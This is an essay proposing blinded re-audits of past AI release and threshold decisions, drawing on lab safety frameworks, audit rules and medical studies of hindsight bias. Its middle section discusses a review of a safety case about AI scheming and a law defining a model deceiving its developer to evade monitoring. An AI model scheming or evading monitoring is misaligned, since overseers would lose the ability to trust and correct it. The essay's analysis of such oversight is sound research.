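# Blinded re-adjudication of past AI safety decisions

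## The decisions under audit and how they are reviewed today

Blinded re-adjudication audits a past decision by giving independent experts only the information that existed before it and asking them to decide again. The AI safety decisions open to such an audit are those in which a company or public body decides whether to release a model, whether a danger threshold has been crossed, or whether to act on an incident. People who review these decisions later usually know how they turned out, which can affect the review.

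In an invented case, a company releases a model in March, and in June a criminal group uses it to break into a hospital network. An auditor collects the test results, memos and safeguard plans that the company held on the day before release, and randomly divides twenty security experts into two panels of ten. Both panels get the same papers, but one also gets a page describing the hospital attack. The auditor asks everyone the same question: on the evidence available before release, would you have released the model? Suppose seven of the ten experts who don't know about the attack say yes, but only three of the ten who do. Since the papers were otherwise identical, the difference was due to either the page about the attack or chance, which could produce a gap this large with only ten people on each panel.

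In this example, the papers are the decision file, and the day before release is the cut-off, after which no information may enter the file. The experts who read about the attack are the informed panel. They take part only so that the auditor can measure how knowing the outcome affects a judgement, an effect that experiments in medicine have found repeatedly. The other ten experts give the verdict on the company.

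### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Outcome bias means judging a decision as better or worse because of how it turned out. Hindsight bias means overestimating, once the outcome is known, how foreseeable it was. A reviewer can have either bias without the other.

Suppose the file in the hospital case supported a 5% chance of a serious attack, and the company's rule allowed release below 10%. A reviewer who accepts both points but still calls the decision reckless because a hospital suffered shows outcome bias. A second reviewer reads the same file, thinks it supported a 30% chance, and condemns the company for breaking its rule. This reviewer's estimate shows hindsight bias, but the condemnation follows logically from it. An auditor who collects only a yes or no cannot tell the two reviewers apart, which is a reason to ask for a probability as well.

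Some movement in the probability is legitimate, though. Suppose the evidence before release implied a 5/6 chance that the model carried a 2% risk of a serious attack and a 1/6 chance that it carried a 20% risk. The overall risk was then 5/6 × 2% + 1/6 × 20% = 5%. Once the attack has happened, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the model carried the 20% risk from 1/6 to 2/3, since (1/6 × 20%) ÷ 5% = 2/3. Anyone deciding today whether to release a similar model should therefore use a risk of 2/3 × 20% + 1/3 × 2% = 14%. The audit of the earlier release should still use 5%, and withholding the outcome means reviewers don't have to undo the update in their heads to get back to that number.

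### Who makes safety calls, and on what evidence

Large AI developers have mostly written down how they make these decisions. A safety framework is a company's published account of which catastrophic risks it tracks, how it tests for them and what it will do about them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar documents, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds. A capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do that would make severe harm much more likely, along with the safeguards the company thinks it would require.

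OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of capability. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if, among other things, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for automated AI research is met when models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or when the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly in part because of automation.

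Judging whether a model has crossed such a line is itself a safety decision, and probably the easiest to get wrong without anyone noticing, because after a mistaken "not crossed" nobody discusses the stronger safeguards. The evidence consists of capability tests and an argument about what they imply. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research-automation threshold of the time, but wrote in its log of policy changes that ruling the threshold out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Competent people could disagree about the same results, so it is worth finding out how many would have reached a different decision.

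The threshold judgement is one input to the release decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a deployment needs, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. At Anthropic, internal experts draft a Risk Report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway. The decision-makers typically see the results of capability and alignment tests, a description of how the model could cause harm, an account of the safeguards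 and how well they work, and a statement of why the benefits justify the remaining risk.

Incident decisions, by contrast, are unscheduled and often have to be made within hours, using whatever evidence has turned up so far, such as logs, monitoring alerts, an account's history or an outside complaint. Someone has to decide whether to shut off access, tell a regulator or call the police. OpenAI considered referring a user to police and decided against it, and that user later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, sets a reporting deadline but still leaves much to judgement. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. One type of critical incident is a model deceiving its developer to get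 around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Two engineers might disagree about whether a given log shows that. The act requires a large developer to describe how it identifies and responds to such incidents, but lets the company choose who decides.

### Looking back from inside the company

No AI company, institute or regulator appears to have run a blinded re-adjudication of a safety decision. In the various reviews they do run, the reviewer knows the original decision and usually its consequences.

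The most common review is the company's own post-mortem, such as the account OpenAI published of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025. Post-mortems tend to follow a visible problem, but Anthropic's self-review of October 2024 did not. In it, Anthropic listed four shortfalls from the first year of its policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It had replaced the test tasks named in the policy without amending the policy. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the tests had not been designed to show the safety margin the policy required. The company concluded that all four had posed minimal risk.

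That conclusion may well be right, but the people who reached it were judging their own employer's conduct, and they knew that a year had passed without disaster. Outcome bias can make a careless decision look careful when the result is good. The missing elicitation techniques would be the most useful item for outsiders to review, because weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, and the uneventful year may have made that gap easier to excuse.

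Under Anthropic's current policy, when the company deploys certain models internally between two Risk Reports, the next report must discuss how it made the decision and whether the decision appears reasonable "in light of any noteworthy new information" that has emerged since. The review therefore includes later evidence, which a cut-off would exclude. This is useful because a company that learns something alarming in May should reconsider what it deployed in April. But it cannot show whether the April decision was sound on the evidence available in April. To find that out as well, the company would have to put a separate question to people who had not seen the May findings.

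### Outside review: the DeepMind safety case

Some companies also submit their reasoning to outsiders. Under its policy, Anthropic sends external reviewers an almost unredacted Risk Report and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on whether the information is adequate, whether the analysis is sound and where they disagree. The reviewers therefore start from a document that already contains the company's conclusions. A full review is required only if the report covers models past the research-automation threshold and the public version omits something important, or if the Trust requests one. Anthropic describes the arrangement as an experiment.

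The review with the fullest published account of its method concerns Google DeepMind. In 2025 the company published a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It concerned scheming, the covert pursuit by an AI system of goals its developer did not intend, and it claimed that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm in this way. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, took the argument apart. Its skeleton is short. Let H stand for severe harm through scheming, S for stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and A for basic situational awareness, roughly a model's grasp of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind argued:

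- H requires both S and A.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks S or lacks A.
- Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot bring about H.

If both premises hold, the conclusion follows, so the reviewers focused on the premises. Six people worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months, using a safety engineering method called Assurance 2.0. Each first read the case alone and noted concerns. The team then checked the scope and logic of the argument, for which two members each took one branch and criticised the other's work. The team also mapped ways the model could cause harm, weighed the test evidence, and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments for the opposite conclusion.

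The reviewers offered two accidents as evidence against the first premise. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, causing estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither accident involved stealth. In each case, a single change made with privileged access was enough to cause the damage under ordinary human oversight, and the reviewers inferred that a misaligned AI might not need exceptional stealth either.

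How much this weakens the premise depends on what counts as severe harm, which DeepMind's paper did not define. The reviewers set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. CrowdStrike meets that threshold because of its financial losses, but Knight Capital does not. Elsewhere DeepMind had described severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and one could reasonably argue that neither case fits that description. The counter-examples still expose a weakness in the safety case, which offered little more than an analogy with human employees to show that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm.

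On the second premise, Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for the claim that the model did not reliably show top-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim the argument needed, that the model lacked such stealth in real deployment. On situational awareness, they again found stronger support for the claim about the tests than for the claim about deployment. They could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as research, nor whether "internal deployment" covered a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

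The exercise is an incomplete model for re-adjudication because the reviewers were not blinded. They worked from DeepMind's published argument, so they knew its conclusion from the start, and by April 2026 they could also have known how the model had performed in use. They deliberately adopted the mindset of trying to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's confirmation bias. Some of their findings, such as a missing definition, would hold for any reviewer. Their grading of evidence as "moderate" or "weak" depends more on who does it. A second team, given the test results without DeepMind's conclusion and without instructions to attack it, might have graded them higher or lower, but with only one team there is no way to tell. The reviewers recognized part of this problem and recommend that future reviewers form their own view of the remaining risk, and of the weakest parts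 of a case, before reading the developer's view.

### Audit duties as of December 2026

Contracted audits are about to become much more common. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees all of it. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirement.

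The White House published the accord's first dates on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them in a table. The dates apply to Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Illinois act adds legal duties for developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and use more than a set amount of computing power to train models.

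| Date | What falls due | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Internal safety team formed, external auditor hired, roadmap for technical controls announced | Accord, voluntary |
| 1 January 2027 | Most provisions of the Illinois act take effect | State law |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards in place; companies aim to hold a board committee review | Accord, voluntary |
| 1 January 2028 | Published safety framework and annual independent audit become compulsory | State law |

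The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. By contrast, the Illinois audit is backed by penalties, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) puts at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The paper also notes that the comparable laws in California and New York require no audit. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) thinks the audit mandate leaves Illinois more exposed to a federal challenge than the other two states.

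Neither the accord nor the act requires anyone to decide a past safety question again. An Illinois auditor will review past decisions, but only for compliance. A developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model. The auditor can confirm that the review took place as described and report full compliance, even if most outside experts would have drawn the opposite conclusion from the assessments. Anthropic already plans a third-party check of this kind about once a year, and its policy limits the check to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

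The act could still make re-adjudication easier. Auditors get access to unredacted versions of what a developer publishes, and the developer must keep the redacted material for five years, so some of the source material for a decision file will exist. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies run a trial audit before 2028. Such a trial could include one or two old decisions, reviewed by a panel that does not know how they turned out.

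### The dispute over independence

Who the auditors will be is more contentious. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord calls for independent assessment without defining who is qualified to do it, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could then meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour, and a firm might assess controls it had helped to design. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the gap is real. The Illinois act closes part of it by barring audits where the developer or auditor has a financial interest in the other, and by forbidding payment that depends on the findings. However, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

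In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different arrangement, in which outside evaluators would be embedded in the company with access close to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish. Krywko collected objections to the proposal in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning that auditors who share an office and a social life with the staff stop wanting to criticise them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, objected to Anthropic reserving the right to redact security-sensitive, privileged or proprietary material. The proposal rules out redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but Edwards still expects commercial and political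 motives to shape the redactions.

Blinding solves part of this. A reviewer who does not know what the company decided cannot lean towards that answer to please a client, and one who never visits the company does not befriend its staff. Blinding does not stop a company from choosing which decisions are reviewed or leaving an awkward memo out of the file.

Chiodo also argues that documents alone are useless to an auditor, however many there are, and that auditors chiefly need access to people. This objection is more serious for re-adjudication than for ordinary audits, because a blinded panel can hardly interview the staff who made a decision. Those staff know the outcome and would probably reveal it, so the panel loses whatever they knew at the time but never wrote down.

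## Evidence from medicine on hiding the outcome

To hide the outcome from a panel, somebody has to remove every trace of later events from the papers, and the panel cannot interview the decision-makers. This is worthwhile only if knowing the outcome substantially changes experts' verdicts and reviewers cannot set it aside when asked. Much of the evidence on both points comes from medicine, where doctors routinely review one another's cases after a patient has died or been injured. Researchers have run randomised experiments on doctors, and a few groups have audited real births using reviewers who did not know how the babies had fared.

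### The first experiments

The research goes back to a 1975 paper that a medical journal reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Fischhoff gave Israeli students a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The students estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups were each told that a different outcome had occurred, so three of the four got a false report. Fischhoff repeated this with different events and classes, for a total of 24 comparisons. In all of them, students who were told that an outcome had occurred gave it a higher average probability than students who had read only the account, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

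The reports also changed which facts the students thought important. One line in the account of the war described British officers learning caution only after sharp reverses. Students who had read of a British victory rated its importance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those who had read of a Gurkha victory. An AI release file may hold dozens of test results and memos, and a reviewer who knows which danger materialised will probably give extra weight to the pages that mention it.

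Baron and Hershey (1988) asked people to judge decisions about medical treatment or monetary gambles, rather than estimate probabilities as in Fischhoff's work. People were given everything the decision-maker had known, but they still rated the thinking as better, and the decision-maker as more competent, when the result was good. A later replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, also asked participants how important it was to consider the outcome when judging the decision. Participants rated this as slightly more important after a success than after a failure.

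Knowing the outcome also influenced professionals judging their peers. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The anaesthetists did not know the purpose of the study. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

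Every patient in that study came to some harm, so it could not provide the comparison a blinded audit depends on, between how doctors judge care when they know the outcome and how the same doctors would judge it without knowing any outcome.

### A randomised study of 191 Dutch doctors

Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, included a group that was not told the outcome. Between August 2022 and May 2023, 191 emergency physicians and general practitioners in the Netherlands, some of them still in training, read four short case descriptions. The cases came from an earlier American study and ranged from excellent to poor care. For each case, software randomly assigned the doctor to read that the patient did well, that the patient came to harm, or nothing about the outcome. The doctors rated the quality of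 care on a six-point scale, which the researchers also reduced to adequate or inadequate, and estimated the probability of a bad outcome. The researchers did not reveal in the invitation what the study was testing.

| Case (quality of care as written) | Measure | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | Rated adequate | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| | Estimated chance of a bad outcome | 32.4% | 14.9% | 20.0% |
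| Trauma (below average) | Rated adequate | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| | Estimated chance of a bad outcome | 43.5% | 32.1% | 31.5% |
| Chest pain (poor) | Rated adequate | 5% | 8% | 24% |
| | Estimated chance of a bad outcome | 62.2% | 49.2% | 38.2% |
| Headache (excellent) | Estimated chance of a bad outcome | 8.0% | 6.6% | 7.4% |

In the abdominal pain case, most doctors who were not told the outcome thought the care adequate (95% confidence interval 73–91%), but fewer than half of those who read that the patient's appendix had perforated thought so (33–57%). A hospital that put this case to reviewers who knew about the perforation would have found them split, even though a large majority of doctors who saw only the evidence available at the time approved of the care.

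In the chest pain case, by contrast, a good outcome changed doctors' judgments more than a bad one. Only 8% of doctors who weren't told the outcome approved of the care, which left little room for a bad outcome to lower the figure. Approval was 5% among doctors told of a bad outcome and 24% among those told of a good one. The size of the increase from 8% to 24% is uncertain, because the intervals for the two figures overlap slightly and the significance test compared all three groups at once. But its direction matters for reviews such as Anthropic's of October 2024, which followed a year without disaster.

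In the headache case, the outcome made no significant difference to the ratings or the estimates. Plaum and colleagues suggest that the bad outcome was so rare that every doctor recognised it as rare, whichever version they read. Excellent care may also leave reviewers little to disagree about. The study had only one such case, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The doctors' probability estimates show hindsight bias, in addition to the outcome bias in their ratings. In the abdominal pain case, doctors put the chance of a bad outcome at 14.9% when they did not know the outcome and at 32.4% when they knew it had been bad. The higher estimates may explain part of the drop in ratings, but the researchers did not include them in their statistical model of the ratings, so the size of that part is unknown.

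Asking for a probability can also reveal an effect that a verdict would mostly miss. In the chest pain case, knowing about the bad outcome changed the share of "adequate" ratings by only three points but raised the estimated risk by 13 points. An auditor who had asked only for a verdict might have concluded that knowing about the harm didn't affect judgments.

These figures may not apply elsewhere. The researchers invited all 767 emergency physicians in the Netherlands and about 100 general practitioners, but most did not take part. Only one participant had experience with a medical disciplinary committee, so the study provides little evidence about experienced investigators. The cases were also much shorter than a real medical record. Plaum and colleagues think a fuller record might make the bias worse, because a reviewer who knows the outcome can search the record for signs that seem to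 point to it. But a fuller record could also reduce the bias by answering questions that a reviewer with only a short description has to guess at, and the study doesn't show which effect would be stronger. This uncertainty is greater for an AI decision file, which could run to hundreds of pages.

### Where the effect is largest

The cases came from a larger American study, *The presence of outcome bias in emergency physician retrospective judgments* (Gupta, Schriger and Tabas, 2011), which randomly assigned 587 emergency physicians to receive either no outcomes or a mixture of good and bad ones across six cases. In all six, physicians rated the care highest after a good outcome and lowest after a bad one. The outcome shifted ratings by about one step, for instance from "good" to "average", when the care was of middling quality, and by less when it was clearly good or clearly bad.

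A British experiment with 93 clinicians, reviewed in the St Emlyn's emergency-medicine blog post *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine* (2019), also found that the effect varied by case. Participants read about three patients whom doctors had sent home, and were randomly told that each had either recovered or died. They rated identical care for a patient with a swollen leg as good if the patient recovered and poor if the patient died. For a patient with a headache, ratings fell from adequate to poor if the patient died. For chest pain, the outcome made no significant difference. In the Netherlands, a chest pain case had shown a clear effect and a headache case none. The quality of the care described in a case is a better guide to the size of the effect than the type of illness.

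This is a problem for audits of AI safety decisions, because few of those decisions resemble the Dutch headache case, in which almost everybody would have agreed anyway. Companies describe some threshold judgements as subjective, and an auditor has little reason to spend money on a decision that no competent person would dispute. Knowledge of the outcome therefore probably has the most influence on the decisions most worth re-adjudicating.

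The evidence is less clear on whether good or bad outcomes distort reviews more. Gupta and colleagues found that good outcomes raised ratings by more than bad outcomes lowered them. The Dutch chest pain case fits that pattern, but in the abdominal pain case the bad outcome lowered approval by 40 points and the good one raised it by only four. Part of that difference arises because approval started at 84%, which left more room to fall than to rise. That explanation doesn't fit the trauma case as well, because approval there started at 31% and the bad outcome still lowered it by more than the good one raised it. An auditor therefore can't apply a standard correction to verdicts from reviewers who knew the outcome, and would have to measure the effect for each decision.

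### Whether a warning would be enough

It would be much easier to tell reviewers the outcome and instruct them to ignore it. Fischhoff tested this in a second experiment with 80 other students, who read the same accounts with an outcome attached but had to answer as if they did not know it.

Fischhoff accepted that his first group of students might have learned something real from the reports, as in the hospital example. That defence does not apply to students who were told to answer as they would have before seeing the report. Their estimates still exceeded those of the uninformed group by 9.2 points on average, not significantly less than the 10.8 points without that instruction. Another group tried to guess how students who did not know the outcome had answered, and their guesses shifted by 8.7 points.

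Baron and Hershey asked some participants whether outcomes should count when judging a decision. Those participants felt that outcomes should not count, but their ratings still changed with the outcome.

*Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* describes a more recent and more encouraging experiment, in which people who knew an outcome estimated its probability first in hindsight and then as if in foresight. Their average estimate dropped from 58.85% to 49.22%, a change about as large as the usual hindsight bias. The contrast between the two questions may have been obvious to them because they answered both, while Fischhoff's students answered only one.

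Even so, the average correction can be right while some people correct too much and others too little. An auditor could tell whether a particular panel had corrected by the right amount only if a blinded panel had judged the same file, and the auditor should then use the blinded panel's verdict.

Experience does not seem to help. Years in practice made no difference in the Dutch study, nor did seniority in the British one. Gupta and colleagues found no sign that the bias was concentrated in particular individuals, so a company could not solve the problem by screening out a few susceptible reviewers. Plaum and colleagues also mention a small body of research in which teaching doctors to recognise cognitive biases did not reduce errors, though it concerned doctors' own mistakes rather than their reviews of other people's.

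Training in safety investigation is more relevant, and *Investigators are human too* (Lea, Budworth and colleagues, 2025) examined it directly. The study gave 212 people three fictional hospital incidents, each with the findings of an investigation. The events and findings stayed the same, but the patient suffered little or no harm, severe harm or death. Participants rated how responsible the staff were and chose from a list of recommendations, some of them punitive. The average responsibility rating rose from 2.99 out of 5 when there was little or no harm to 3.25 when the patient died. The shift is small, but it could affect several decisions in a real investigation, from what to investigate to what to recommend.

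Lea and colleagues conclude that expertise in patient safety reduces outcome bias without removing it. Their figures are better evidence that the bias persists than that expertise reduces it. The 41 experts held staff less responsible overall than members of the public did. But the share of people who chose a punitive recommendation was nine percentage points higher in both groups when the patient died than when there was little harm, rising from 15% to 24% among experts and from 25% to 34% among the public. The sample of experts is too small to measure their change well. The study also recruited participants through adverts on Twitter, so its experts may not be typical.

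Ratings of how avoidable the incident was stayed near 4 out of 5 whatever the outcome. Everyone in the study knew that an error had occurred, even when the patient was unharmed, and Lea and colleagues suspect that this knowledge alone made the incidents look avoidable. If they are right, hiding how much damage an AI incident did would not be enough, because reviewers who knew that a company had recorded an incident would already be inclined to think someone should have prevented it.

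A small focus-group study gives some idea of how knowing the outcome affects people's judgment. In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (2022), Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues gave British doctors a psychiatric case based on a real homicide inquiry and revealed an ending halfway through the discussion. Depending on the group, the patient died by suicide, killed someone else, or did neither. In preliminary results from ten participants, the doctors kept to the management plans they had already favoured. But those who learned of the homicide began to stress passages about risk to others they had previously passed over, much as Fischhoff's students had reweighted the facts about the war. Those who learned that nothing bad had happened became far more favourable to the original plan.

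Ten people are too few to establish much, but their plans held steady, which suggests that it is useful to have reviewers write down their answers before they learn the outcome. This leaves a record that later knowledge can't alter. A commentary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, goes further, recommending that people classifying diagnostic mistakes never be told the outcome. Lea and colleagues list blinding among the remedies that researchers still need to test in investigations. The experiments show that knowing the outcome distorts verdicts, but they used invented or abbreviated cases, and a blinded review of real records raises practical problems that don't arise in vignette studies.

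### New Zealand: 35 injured babies among 105 healthy ones

A New Zealand team encountered the problem in its own work. Neonatal encephalopathy is disturbed brain function in the first week of a baby's life, often caused by a lack of oxygen around the time of birth. Staff watch for danger during labour with a cardiotocograph, a trace of the baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions. If the trace looks bad enough, they can take a blood sample from the baby's scalp or deliver at once.

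The national committee that reviews deaths and injuries around birth first reviewed cases without hiding the outcome. *Contributory factors and potentially avoidable neonatal encephalopathy associated with perinatal asphyxia* (Sadler, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) describes a review of 83 babies born in 2010 and 2011 who were injured after a labour with no sudden emergency. A team from several professions reviewed the records using a structured form. They found contributory factors in 84% of cases and judged 55% of them potentially avoidable. The most frequent theme was how staff had used and interpreted the fetal heart rate trace. But every reviewer knew that all the babies had suffered a brain injury, and Sadler and colleagues acknowledged that the teams could not assess the traces fairly for that reason.

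An earlier American experiment gave good grounds for the concession. 123 health professionals read 42 traces before and after learning how each baby had done, and were more pessimistic about the traces the second time.

Three of the people behind the national review then helped design a blinded study of the same births. Farquhar, Armstrong and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician Identification of Birth Asphyxia Using Intrapartum Cardiotocography Among Neonates*, proceeded as follows:

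1. They took the 35 babies from the national review whose records included at least an hour of readable trace, starting two hours or more before birth.
2. They randomly selected 105 comparison births from the same two years at one large hospital. These babies were plainly healthy, with near-perfect scores at birth, normal blood results and no admission to intensive care.
3. They recruited five midwives and five obstetricians who worked on labour wards and had completed a course in reading traces within the previous two years. Their median experience was 16 years.
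4. They described the work to these clinicians as a quality improvement project, without mentioning brain injury or revealing any outcome.
5. They put all 140 births online in random order. For each one, the clinicians saw the trace from the second-to-last hour before birth and a short clinical history, including drugs given and examination findings.
6. The clinicians filled in a standard form on the features of the trace, classified it as normal, suspicious or abnormal, and wrote down what they would do next.

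On average, the clinicians called 75% of the traces from injured babies abnormal, but they would have acted immediately, by taking a blood sample or delivering the baby, on only 41%. They called 33% of the traces from healthy babies abnormal and would have acted immediately on 13%.

Experienced clinicians detected three out of four injured babies, a result that Farquhar and colleagues stress. It is less impressive given that the same clinicians also classified a third of the traces from thriving babies as abnormal. The average clinician would have intervened in about 14 of the 35 injured births and about 14 of the 105 healthy ones. On an ordinary ward, the same habits would lead to far more interventions in healthy births than in injured ones, because only about 1.3 in every 1,000 babies born at term in New Zealand had the condition.

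The national review could not have shown this, because it included no healthy births. If its team had examined 83 uneventful deliveries with the same form, it might have found contributory factors in many of those too. An investigation of an AI incident has the same limitation if it examines only the model that caused trouble. Suppose it finds that staff overlooked an ambiguous warning in the test results. Nobody can know whether overlooking this warning was unusual without checking how often similar ones appeared for models that caused no trouble.

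The percentages from the two New Zealand studies can't be compared, because the teams answered different questions from different evidence. The earlier team used the whole record of 83 births to judge whether an injury was avoidable. The blinded team read one hour of trace from 35 of those births and chose a next step. The blinded study still changes how the earlier finding should be read, because most of its trained clinicians would not have acted at once on a typical trace from an injured baby. Where the staff on duty also held back during that hour, they often did what a competent colleague would have done.

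The gap between 75% and 41% also matters for how an audit is designed. Many clinicians thought a trace abnormal and still chose to wait, which can be sensible because an emergency delivery has its own risks. If the researchers had asked only whether the trace was abnormal, the staff on duty would have looked negligent in most cases. Asking only about action would have hidden how often the clinicians recognized the abnormality. A panel reviewing an AI release could similarly agree that a test result was worrying but disagree about whether to delay the release.

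A year later, the researchers asked the same ten clinicians to assess the first 30 traces again. Individual clinicians gave the same answer as before on whether a trace was abnormal in 63% to 93% of cases (about 77% on average), and on whether to act in 70% to 93% (about 86% on average). The traces had not changed and nobody had learned the outcome in between, so the changed answers show how much an expert's judgement varies without new information. A single reviewer who disagrees with a past decision might therefore have agreed with it in another month.

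Four of the ten clinicians also agreed poorly with their colleagues about when to act. The main pattern held without them, though the share of injured babies that the panel would have acted on fell from 41% to 36%, and the share of healthy babies from 13% to 7%.

The study differed from a real ward in several ways. The clinicians worked at a computer, with no time limit or frightened patient, and saw only one hour of a labour that may have lasted all day. A quarter of the births they assessed had ended in injury, many times the normal rate. The healthy babies were also exceptionally healthy, so their traces may have been easier to distinguish from those of injured babies than an average baby's would be. This probably made the clinicians look more accurate, and a panel would have the same advantage if it compared an AI model that caused an incident with one that was never remotely dangerous.

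### Norway: two open examiners and two blinded ones

A Norwegian audit, which used full clinical histories instead of an hour of trace, shows how easily a study can arrange blinding and then lose its benefit. Bjellmo, Hjelle and colleagues (2019), in *Adherence to guidelines and suboptimal practice in term breech delivery*, studied breech births (bottom or feet first) between 1999 and 2015 in which the baby died during labour or within 28 days of birth. For each death, they looked for two breech births in which the baby had survived, at the same hospital, by the same method of delivery and as close as possible in time. After exclusions, the main comparison covered 19 hospital births that ended in death and 29 that did not.

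Two senior obstetricians, both co-authors, reviewed the complete hospital records and any autopsy reports, so they knew the outcomes. Each judged independently whether the delivery had followed Norwegian guidelines, whether the care had been "optimal or suboptimal", and whether a planned caesarean would have prevented the death. They then agreed on a joint answer.

Two more obstetricians reviewed the same births without knowing which babies had died. They worked in other cities, and one had helped write Norway's guidelines and the other Denmark's. They received a detailed written summary of each pregnancy and delivery and copies of the heart-rate traces, but nothing on the baby's condition after birth. Working separately, they completed a questionnaire on departures from the guidelines and the quality of care. For every birth, they also predicted whether the baby had lived or died and said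 whether a planned caesarean would have prevented a death if there had been one.

The prediction helped check the blinding. If the blinded pair had guessed the deaths correctly far more often than chance, either the medical evidence pointed strongly to the outcome or something in the summaries had revealed it. If they had guessed no better than chance, knowing the outcome could not have influenced their judgement of the care much.

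The paper's main result on quality is that care was suboptimal in seven of the 19 births that ended in death (37%) and in two of the 29 others (7%), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.020). In six of the seven, the examiners thought staff had responded wrongly to an abnormal heart rate. A reader who knows that two examiners were blinded might take the difference as a blinded finding.

The figures come from a meeting at which all four examiners settled on a shared answer, so they don't show what the blinded examiners concluded on their own. Two of the four knew which babies had died. These two had also read the full records and could speak with more authority about each case, so the blinded pair had reason to defer to them. The published article does not give the blinded pair's own ratings or the number of deaths they predicted correctly, and its supplementary file contains only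 a list of guideline items. Readers therefore can't tell whether the blinded pair also saw a difference of 30 percentage points or a much smaller one that grew in discussion.

With so few births, a small bias could change the result. If knowing about the deaths swayed the group's judgement in just two of the seven cases, the comparison without that influence would be five of 19 against two of 29, or 26% against 7%. The same statistical test then gives a p-value of about 0.10, which is not significant by most journals' standards.

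The paper's more objective measure gives some reason to suspect that knowing the outcome influenced the examiners. Care in all 48 hospital births had followed the guidelines in force at the time. When the examiners applied the stricter 2014 guidelines, they found departures in 11% of the births that ended in death and 14% of the others, so there was no sign of worse care among the deaths. The large difference appeared only on the question that Bjellmo and colleagues describe as highly subjective. The guidelines could cover heart-rate traces in too little detail to capture the real failures, and a subjective question could also leave more room for knowledge of the outcome to affect the answer.

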